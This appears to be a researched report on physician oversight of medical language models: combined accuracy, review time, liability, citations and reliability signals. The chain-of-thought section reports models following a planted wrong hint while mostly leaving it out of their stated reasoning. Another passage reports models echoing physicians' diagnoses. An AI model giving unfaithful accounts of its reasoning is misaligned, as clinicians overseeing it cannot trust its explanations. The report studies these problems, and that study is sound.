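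When physicians answered first, Everett and colleagues could see how the model changed their answers. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, almost always by a single point. In those 12 cases the model led the physician to a worse answer, which is the opposite of a physician overriding a better answer from the model.

Who answered first also affected the model. In a small sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the model's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A model that has read the physician's opinion is therefore a poor check on it. A hospital could avoid this by giving the model only the case and having the physician write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's.

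All these trials used written cases and versions of GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so a newer model would probably score higher.

### When the pair does worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. On average, a person working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23 (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores). The combination did better than the best of the two alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse when the AI outperformed people.

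The error formula applies directly to the second pattern. If a person sees the machine's answer to every case and the pair still scores lower than the machine alone, the person's changes must have done more harm than good.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers. People did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again scored lower than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most studies had not tested the AI alone.

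That benchmark is also slightly unfair to the combination, because luck usually inflates the higher of two measured scores somewhat. The results varied enormously between experiments, which covered creative work as well as decisions. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the 2026 paper, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This exploratory finding suggests that hospitals have options besides having a physician approve everything or nothing.

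### The argument for unsupervised AI

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues took the pattern much further in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026. They argue that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen. Once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, they say, a physician who tries to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some, and maybe many, medical workflows by 2030.

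Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists much of the evidence used to argue that a clinician's override can make the result worse. OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. A Microsoft system did about four times as well as physicians on 56 difficult cases, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone, which does not show that they did worse.

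The best support probably comes from a 2023 trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. But insulin adjustment has a clear target and frequent measurements, unlike most care in a general clinic.

Emanuel and his co-authors attribute harmful overrides partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after being told that it is more accurate. About 75% of studies of algorithm aversion have found it, and it is strongest among experts. The Kenyan officers' response to red alerts would fit this explanation, although the trial did not examine why they responded as they did.

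In an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*), Emanuel says that the better the AI, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake, and gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The arithmetic supports this. If the AI errs 0.1% of the time and the physician catches 60% of those errors, review helps only if the physician spoils fewer than about one in 1,700 correct outputs.

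Nobody has shown that a model is right 99.9% of the time in general practice. A model that puts the correct diagnosis first in 60% of hard cases leaves many errors for a physician to catch. But a physician who solves 16% of such cases alone may struggle to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.

Three of the four writers have financial interests in the field. Emanuel is a partner at Oak HC/FT, an investment firm with health care holdings. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which offers AI-based primary care, and his father Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they are a good reason to check the evidence independently. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* criticises JAMA for publishing the article and notes that a press release called the opinion piece a peer-reviewed study.

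### What the critics dispute

Critics mainly object that most of the evidence for the prediction comes from simulations. Southwick quotes the cardiologist Eric Topol's view that the claim "remains unproven". A 2026 supplement in Nature Medicine, *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, draws a similar conclusion from studies that compare AI with physicians. Emanuel and his co-authors accept that the evidence is mostly from simulations, and Emanuel blames this partly on the lack of rules for testing autonomous AI on patients. Few critics say the prediction is impossible, and Prasad, a physician who replied to the article, thinks AI could well make some medical decisions better than most doctors.

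Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study that compared AI with physicians using real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. The study was limited because the cases were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary complaints, and the experts who decided which advice was better were not blinded. The AI also made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. This might be useful in practice, because the clinic could send those patients to a physician and leave the easier ones to the AI. That would work only if the AI's confidence was low in the cases that needed a physician.

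Rare, dangerous errors are a harder problem for the case against supervision, because a model can have the best average score and still miss a fatal condition. You Can Know Things' *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, written by an emergency physician about a different study, explains that emergency doctors deliberately list unlikely but deadly causes of a symptom such as chest pain. They will lose points for this on a test that scores the final diagnosis. The same test could also count a physician's override as harmful when it added a sensible precaution.

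Emanuel and his co-authors concede that models still behave unpredictably under adversarial testing, where researchers try to make them fail, and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, including on cases with unusual features. But Everett and colleagues found that AI advice reduced the number of very low scores among physicians. Physicians may therefore need protection from their own worst mistakes too, and which kind of care has fewer very bad outcomes can't be determined by comparing averages.

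Another objection is that these studies do not measure some parts of care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that doing better on measurable steps does not always make patients better off. He cites the Kenyan trial, where the records improved but treatment failure did not clearly fall. He also wants studies to measure trust, communication and unintended harm. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, makes the broader point that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine.

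Ranji's point applies equally to supervised AI, because better records under a physician's supervision would not prove that patients benefit either. If patients value a doctor's explanation, a clinic could have a doctor talk with them and still let the model choose the drug.

### Deskilling

Deskilling is the loss of ability that follows when people leave a task to a machine. Emanuel and his co-authors give it as one reason physicians will fall further behind AI. They cite a study of endoscopists whose skills appeared to decline after they worked with AI during colonoscopies. The study was observational, so something else could have caused the decline. The endoscopists were also looking for abnormalities on a video screen, which is quite different from checking a written diagnosis.

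If the same thing happens to physicians who review language models, the break-even point will rise. Suppose reviewers spoil 2% of correct outputs, and the share of errors they catch falls from 60% to 40%. The model's error rate above which review helps then rises from about 3.2% to about 4.8%. A model that errs 4% of the time would have benefited from the original reviewers, but the deskilled ones would make its results slightly worse.

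Deskilling is an awkward argument for removing physicians altogether, because they would then get even less practice. Emanuel himself says hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI during power cuts and cyberattacks. Those doctors would have to keep practicing on real cases, including some the model might have handled better.

The trials described here were too short to detect deskilling. The written-case experiments took each physician about an hour, and the Kenyan trial enrolled patients for less than three months. Agweyu and colleagues call for research into designs that make clinicians think for themselves while using the model, and perhaps improve their skills.

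## Is there time for the review, and who answers when it fails?

Clinicians spend about as long on each message with drafted replies as without them, which leaves little time for checking the drafts. When an error gets through, the doctor who approved the text is the obvious person to blame. Experiments with mock jurors suggest that a doctor who rejects a model's advice is often in a worse legal position than one who follows it.

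### What drafts do to a clinician's time

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-controlled study of drafting time, run at the University of California, San Diego, in the summer of 2023. Fifty-two physicians volunteered to receive drafts written by GPT-4. A random 25 got them immediately and the other 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 colleagues worked without drafts. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent 21.8% longer reading before they began to reply (95% confidence interval 5.2% to 41.0%), and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time writing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had designed the study to detect a 20% cut in the time spent answering messages.

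*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and compared their work during that time with their earlier work. The clinicians used 20% of the available drafts, and their time per reply did not change significantly. However, their average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion. Only 73 of them completed both surveys, and the study had no comparison group, so enthusiasm for a new tool may explain part of the improvement. The drafts may also have made replies easier to begin, or the clinicians may have thought less hard about their answers, which could make the replies less safe.

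*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 messages from 100 clinicians in Groningen, the Netherlands, who had drafts from GPT-4. Clinicians who kept at least a tenth of the draft's wording took a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply and 74 seconds writing it, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started with a blank page. The median total times were almost the same, at 153 seconds with a draft and 157 seconds from a blank page. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the two sets of messages may have differed.

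The median Groningen draft was about 53 words long. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading it takes about 13 of the 19 extra seconds. That leaves about six seconds to compare the draft with the patient's record, although some clinicians may have made that comparison while editing.

Later work has found modest savings at best. At a large New York health system, AI drafts cut message turnaround time by 6.76%, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). But the system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more text to review. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the best models in the Dartmouth study presented in July 2026 reduced expected editing work by 25–26%. This figure estimates how much text a clinician would have to change and excludes the time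 needed to find the errors. AI scribes reduce mental effort but also save only a few minutes a day, according to the American Society of Nephrology's statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

### The minutes needed to check 20 drafts

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which clinicians handled up to 20 messages a day and spent 50 minutes in the inbox, over a third of it outside working hours. The times below, for a physician checking 20 drafts of 160 words each, are assumptions because nobody has established how long a proper check takes.

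| Step | Assumed seconds per draft |
|---|---|
| Read the patient's message | 30 |
| Read the draft at 240 words a minute | 40 |
| Check medicines, recent results and the last note | 60 |
| Look for anything the draft has left out | 20 |
| Correct the draft and send it | 60 |
| Total | 210 |

At 210 seconds each, 20 drafts take 70 minutes. In San Diego, the physicians who got drafts first spent a median of 31 seconds reading and 65 seconds writing per message in their second three weeks, or about 32 minutes for 20 messages. The Groningen median of 153 seconds gives 51 minutes. Stanford's mean of 268 seconds gives 89 minutes, which would be enough to cover the 70. A mean is better than a median for estimating a daily total, but this one includes messages that stayed open for many minutes, perhaps while the clinician was doing something else.

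Physicians already had to read messages and consult records before drafts were introduced, so the change in their time is more informative than these totals. Under the table's assumptions, each draft adds a minute of work (40 seconds to read it and 20 to look for omissions), or 20 minutes a day. When the first San Diego group got its drafts, its median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, which adds less than two minutes a day. Some physicians probably ignored the drafts or checked them while editing, so the gap between expected and actual review time could be smaller. But writing time did not clearly fall, so there is no sign that physicians made time for review by typing less.

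A better model would reduce the time physicians spend on corrections, but not the time they spend reading and checking, at least while the hospital relies on them to find errors. The number of messages is also rising. Patients in a national American analysis wrote 0.99 portal messages each in 2020 and 2.5 in 2025, according to AONL's *Patient portal messages climb, altering care delivery*. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, a paper on AI-written clinical notes, proposes that clinicians have a finite "verification budget" and stop trusting a tool once checking it exceeds that budget.

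### The argument that review moves the blame

Even with enough time, people are poor at watching for rare failures. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, JAMA, 2024) argued that hospitals should not rely on clinicians' vigilance to make AI safe, and suggested ways of designing the work to support that vigilance. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, The Lancet, June 2026) went further, describing human oversight as largely symbolic because it often shrinks to a cursory approval under time pressure.

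Toro-Tobon and colleagues add an argument about responsibility. In their example, an endocrinologist judges from an ultrasound that a patient's thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have a needless biopsy. To override it, the doctor must document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the patient's cancer is diagnosed late and the doctor may be liable.

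The developer sold the tool and set its threshold for raising a flag, yet the doctor has to settle the disagreement. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that review makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see, when they already have little time to care for patients. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* similarly objects that the clinician's part in the decision shrinks to a "sense check" while the clinician remains legally accountable for all of it.

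The thyroid tool reads images. A language model that drafts messages creates a slightly different problem, because a doctor who approves a bad draft may not know there was anything to disagree with. In San Diego, replies that began as drafts carried a default line stating that part of the message was generated automatically and that the named doctor had reviewed and edited it. That line would give a patient harmed by the advice written evidence of the doctor's review, however brief the review was.

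### What mock jurors decide

To win a malpractice case, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the injury. In the United States, a jury often decides whether the doctor acted reasonably, after hearing experts from both sides. German courts rely mainly on experts they appoint themselves. Few real cases about medical AI have reached judgment, so researchers have asked people to judge hypothetical ones.

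Some legal scholars had predicted that doctors would avoid unusual advice from AI because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested this prediction in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They recruited about 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the responses of 1,356. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor had consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. The system recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient came to harm in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

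Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table gives the average ratings, where a higher number means less risk of liability.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
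|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The article prints the physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale, and its confidence intervals fit 6.07.

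All four groups gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice. Rejecting unusual advice and giving standard care did not clearly protect the doctor. Tacconelli and colleagues present their American result as a replication. The pattern is similar, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 0.7 points, down from 1.9 in the earlier study. People may have become less impressed by AI in the three years between the studies. The samples also differed, and the later study excluded almost half of its American participants, mainly for failing attention checks or not finishing.

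Two experiments on radiologists come closer to the thyroid dilemma. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the scenario involved no AI, compared with nearly three-quarters when the AI had found the bleed and half when the AI had also missed it. When both had missed it, only a third sided with the patient if they were also told how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

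Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the other experiment, in which 282 people considered a similar case where the AI had correctly flagged the scan. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's flag already showing, nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read the scan before and after seeing the flag. A second reading may protect the doctor, but it takes time that a busy clinic may not have. According to AJMC (2026), the effect on liability is unknown when the AI misses the abnormality.

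Overriding a flag that proves correct seems legally dangerous from these results, which supports half of the argument about the thyroid nodule. None of the experiments tested the other half, in which a doctor accepts a false alarm and orders a needless biopsy. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, says radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of extra tests.

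This incentive works against physician review, because reviewers are useful only if they are willing to disagree with the model, and fear of lawsuits is a poor basis for deciding how often to override it.

Participants in the mock trials read a short case description and did not hear opposing experts or argue with other jurors, and real cases often settle before a jury hears them. Every scenario assumed the patient had been injured, so the experiments cannot show how likely an injury was. The scenarios involved dosing advice and scans, so we can only guess how a jury would treat a doctor who skimmed and approved a language model's draft.

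### The case for keeping the clinician answerable

Shifting all the blame to developers would create other problems. A medical board can suspend a doctor's licence, but no comparable board can bar a model from practice. The doctor may also know things about the patient that are not in the record. The dizzy patient with the new blood pressure tablet might live alone or drive a bus, and either fact could change the right answer. Without a responsible clinician, a patient who has been harmed might have to work out whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the company that runs the record system or the hospital that wrote the prompt.

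Medical Protection, which defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, includes a clinician's final sign-off in its framework for AI, though it also discusses the limits of such oversight.

These are good reasons for a doctor to explain what happened and put it right, but weaker reasons for the doctor to pay for a fault that he or she had no realistic chance of finding. The legal test already partly allows for this, since it is based on what a careful doctor could reasonably have done in the circumstances. A doctor who rejects advice from a generally more accurate machine is not automatically negligent when the machine proves right. However, the mock jurors' ratings suggest that lay people may hold doctors to a stricter standard than the legal test.

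### Shared liability and protected time

Most proposals for sharing responsibility focus on keeping a tool safe and include little about who compensates a harmed patient. A 2025 report from a JAMA summit recommends involving developers, clinicians, regulators and patients throughout a tool's life, according to Stanford Medicine (2025). A hospital could follow this advice and still leave the doctor as the only defendant.

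The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, backed by training and monitoring. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that in the longer term he wants regulators and hospitals to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work without constant supervision. A narrower role would at least make it easier to identify what a doctor had failed to do. If a doctor were responsible only for checking the drug and dose, for example, someone else would be responsible for a missed referral.

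The closest thing to a real trial of shifted liability is in Utah, where Doctronic, the company behind the prescription renewal pilot, has malpractice insurance for its AI system. No published study seems to have tested whether sharing liability makes developers or doctors more careful.

A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists time among four conditions for meaningful oversight, along with knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. An editorial published with the national count of portal messages urges health systems to schedule time for the inbox, since clinicians otherwise answer messages after hours. Some health systems may already do this, but scheduled inbox time does not guarantee time to check drafts.

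The Boston supervisors who watched AMIE's chats effectively had protected time, but the study did not compare them with hurried supervisors. The g-AMIE simulation, in which review seemed to save time, did not vary the time available either.

Protected time for review would be expensive. If a proper check adds 20 minutes a day, as in the worked example, a hospital with 100 physicians would need about 33 extra physician hours each day, or roughly four more full-time doctors. No trial appears to have compared the errors that physicians miss with and without protected time, so it is unknown whether it would make messages safer. A hospital could test this by planting errors in messages and giving a random half of its physicians more time to review them.

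## Do explanations and warning signals help the reviewer?

Explanations tend to help when the model is right, but little evidence shows that they help physicians notice when it is wrong. In a study of a tool that cited its sources, physicians who had the correct answer usually gave it up when they thought a source supported a wrong one. A warning signal did better in a small randomised trial, but the trial can't show which part of the signal helped.

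Suppose a model drafts a reply telling the dizzy patient that she can halve her blood pressure tablet. A hospital could put four kinds of information beside the draft.

| Information | What it tells the doctor | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, such as her age or last blood pressure reading | Which parts of the record most affected the output | A factor may have mattered for a bad reason |
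| The model's written reasoning | An argument for the advice | The model may have reached the advice some other way |
| Cited sources | Where to check the advice | A source may not exist, or may discuss the right drug without supporting the advice |
| A signal of reliability, such as a red or green light | How closely to check the draft | The light may be green when the advice is wrong |

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tests explanations in clinical decision support. It relies on a distinction between faithful explanations, which reflect how the model reached its answer, and plausible ones, which merely convince the reader. A doctor reading a draft can judge only whether the explanation is plausible.

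### Heatmaps and a biased model

Most research on explaining which factors influenced an AI's output involves older systems that predict a single outcome or classify an image. One common method, SHAP, estimates how much each piece of information raised or lowered a prediction. For scans, the usual explanation is a heatmap, which colours the regions that most influenced the result.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of heatmaps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from nine written cases. An AI model, which was not a language model, rated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the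 chest X-ray.

Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points. Healthcare Dive reports that this improvement was not statistically significant.

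These percentages don't apply to language models, which give their reasons in words, but the study design is still relevant because it tests whether clinicians reject advice when they can see that it has a bad basis. Heatmaps may be an unusually hard test of this. Jabbour points out that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means, and a sentence such as "I suspect pneumonia because she is 82" would reveal the flaw more plainly. But a language model might not write that sentence even if it had based its answer on the patient's age.

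Other studies have found small or uncertain benefits from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the gain from adding the explanation could easily be chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a better result, but the researchers gave participants only correct advice, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would also have made wrong advice more convincing.

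*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a small study of software that identifies genetic syndromes from photographs, provides more hopeful evidence. When the software was wrong, users lost nearly three times as much confidence if they saw an explanation, though the estimates were very imprecise. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Abbas, Jeong and Lee, 2025) reviewed 62 studies and found a lack of research on whether explanations are faithful, trusted or usable in real clinics.

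### Does the written reasoning reflect how the model got its answer?

A language model can write out its reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these steps explain the answers of three 2025 models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

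Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer, each with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then removed one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. If a model had really chosen a diagnosis because of a baby's silver hair, for example, removing that detail should often change its answer. Only about 10% of removals changed the answer.

This figure probably understates how many of the reasons mattered. If five findings point to the same disease, four may be enough to diagnose it, so removing one might not change the model's diagnosis even if the model had used it. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one passage at a time gives only a lower bound.

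They also report that removals improved the models' answers more often than they harmed them, and take this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. However, the improvement rate covers only questions the model first got wrong (eight of the 100 for ChatGPT-5), while the harm rate covers only those it first got right. Across all the questions, the removals lowered each model's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points.

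Their experiment with hints is stronger evidence. The researchers added a line to each question, naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74–85% of runs, and their accuracy fell by 65–74 points. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it about half the time but still followed it in 80% of runs.

A user's claim to know the answer is some evidence for that answer, and the automated search for mentions of the hint could have missed subtle ones. Even so, a model in a clinic might adopt a wrong diagnosis from a referral letter and then justify it from the patient's symptoms. The doctor could easily mistake this for an independent opinion. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model's own list of diagnoses often repeated the physician's when the physician had answered first.

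Researchers disagree about how much such experiments prove. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues for the claim in its title, but cites a paper arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. An explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, but some of the reasons it gives may still have influenced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the "clearest gap" in tests of clinical reasoning. It describes a study by Afolabi and colleagues as the closest attempt to fill this gap, but notes that the study was small and used only multiple-choice questions.

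Unfaithful or mistaken reasoning can persuade doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors.

### Sources that exist but do not support the answer

A doctor can check a cited source without knowing how the model works, which is an advantage over written reasoning. The source has to exist, though, and older models often invented references. In *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests*, researchers could confirm the existence of only 60 of the 162 references (37%) they checked from a chat tool that ran GPT-4.

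Doctors don't reliably remove invented references. In *Evolving Consultation*, ophthalmologists answered questions with help from ChatGPT-4o, and 44% of the references in their answers were invented, compared with 5% in the model's own answers. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, but the 44% figure alone shows that the doctors missed many invented references.

Retrieval-augmented tools should largely avoid this problem because they cite documents from a library, but they can still cite a real document that doesn't support the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested how physicians respond to such sources. The study's tool, CORA, searched dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then showed its answer with the passages it had used. In the test with physicians, it ran on Llama-4 Scout,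 which a hospital can run on its own computers.

Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and passages, judged whether each passage supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. On the questions that three physicians rated, they judged 60.6% of the passages supportive.

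The table covers the cases where either CORA or the physician, but not both, was right at first.

| First answers | Physician judged at least one passage supportive | Physician judged no passage supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer (76.9%) | 17 of 50 switched (34.0%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right | 8 of 23 kept the right answer (34.8%) | 23 of 25 kept it (92.0%) |

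Trusting a passage that seemed supportive was sensible on average. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases in the middle column (84%), and physicians gained 93 correct answers there and lost 15. But they gave up a correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong, which is when a reviewer is most needed.

Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good and bad passages, so they cannot show that the passages changed the physicians' minds. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more likely to rate its passages as supportive. Chanda and colleagues suggest an experiment that would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, only match their topic, or contradict them. The 34.8% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%, because the most worrying group had only 23 cases.

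Conditions for review could be worse in a clinic than in this study. The physicians had to judge every passage, and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. The questions also came from the 45.5% of the full set for which CORA's search had found enough evidence by the system's own criteria. A doctor with a full inbox might see that a draft has a citation and never open the source. In an experiment that Chanda and colleagues cite, people without expert knowledge reported more trust in answers with citations even when the citations were random.

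Software could do some of this checking. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes checking each claim in an answer separately. This could show the doctor which sentences lack support. For the dizzy patient, such a check might confirm that a guideline allows a lower dose but miss that the draft has no question about fainting.

### A traffic light for the model's advice

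A reliability signal is meant to direct a doctor's attention to the drafts most likely to be wrong, without giving reasons for the advice. This could help a doctor who has 20 drafts to check.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, preprint, 2 June 2026) tested warning signals in a randomised trial. Seventy-two physicians trained in using AI assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases. The control group saw only the advice, while the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each piece of advice.

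According to the registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the light's colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the benchmark accuracy were 90%, ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% would average about 87% and produce a red light. The ratings were not fully independent of the advice, because GPT-5.1 was rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1.

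Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered their list of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. It measured the quality of their reasoning, not the share of planted errors they caught. Given the wide confidence interval, the benefit could be large or barely noticeable.

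Every physician in the treatment group received both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, so the trial cannot separate their effects. The benchmark figure may have made physicians more careful with all the advice while the light did nothing, or the light may have produced the whole effect. To find out, the researchers would need two more groups, one that saw only the benchmark figure and one that saw only the light. The answer would matter to a hospital because the figure requires only adding a line of text, while the light requires running three models on every draft.

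The light can also be wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that reviewers catch 40% of errors without a light. With one, they catch 70% of errors when it is red and only 20% when it is not, because they relax. If the light is red for a share *s* of the errors, the overall catch rate is

0.7*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*).

A light that is red for 80% of errors raises the catch rate to 60%. One that is red for only 30% lowers it to 35%, which is worse than having no light. With these numbers, the light has to flag at least 40% of errors to avoid lowering the catch rate. False alarms also take up the doctor's time and may lead the doctor to make correct advice worse.

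The light may also work better on planted errors than on a model's own mistakes. GPT-5.1 might detect an error that a researcher had inserted but could still assign high confidence to a mistake of its own. Using raters from different companies should help, although models trained on similar text may share some mistakes. In the experiments by Fox and colleagues, automated judges did little better than chance at detecting omissions, so a green light would be weak evidence that a draft had left nothing out.

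### Whether a responsible physician needs an explanation

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued that current explanations cannot assure a doctor that an individual decision is right. For example, a heatmap over a patient's lung shows that the software used that part of the image, but not whether it detected an infection or a shadow from a medical device. They preferred thorough validation of the model.

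Later papers raise other objections to explanations. *To explain or not to explain?* warns that they can make wrong predictions harder to recognise, and that clinicians may mistake a correlation for a cause. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* adds that explanation methods can be unstable and may not accurately represent the model's logic.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues for explanations using the example of a model that helps doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The model has learned that patients with asthma are less likely to die, which was true in its training data only because hospitals had sent those patients to intensive care. A doctor who trusted the model without knowing its reasons might send a patient with asthma home, but would probably object if they saw asthma listed as a protective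 factor.

This example shows that explanations can reveal a serious flaw, but that doesn't mean every doctor needs one for every patient. The developer or hospital could find the flaw before using the model and correct it for everyone. That would be more reliable than hoping each doctor notices it, especially since the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues gained little from seeing that a model relied on irrelevant features.

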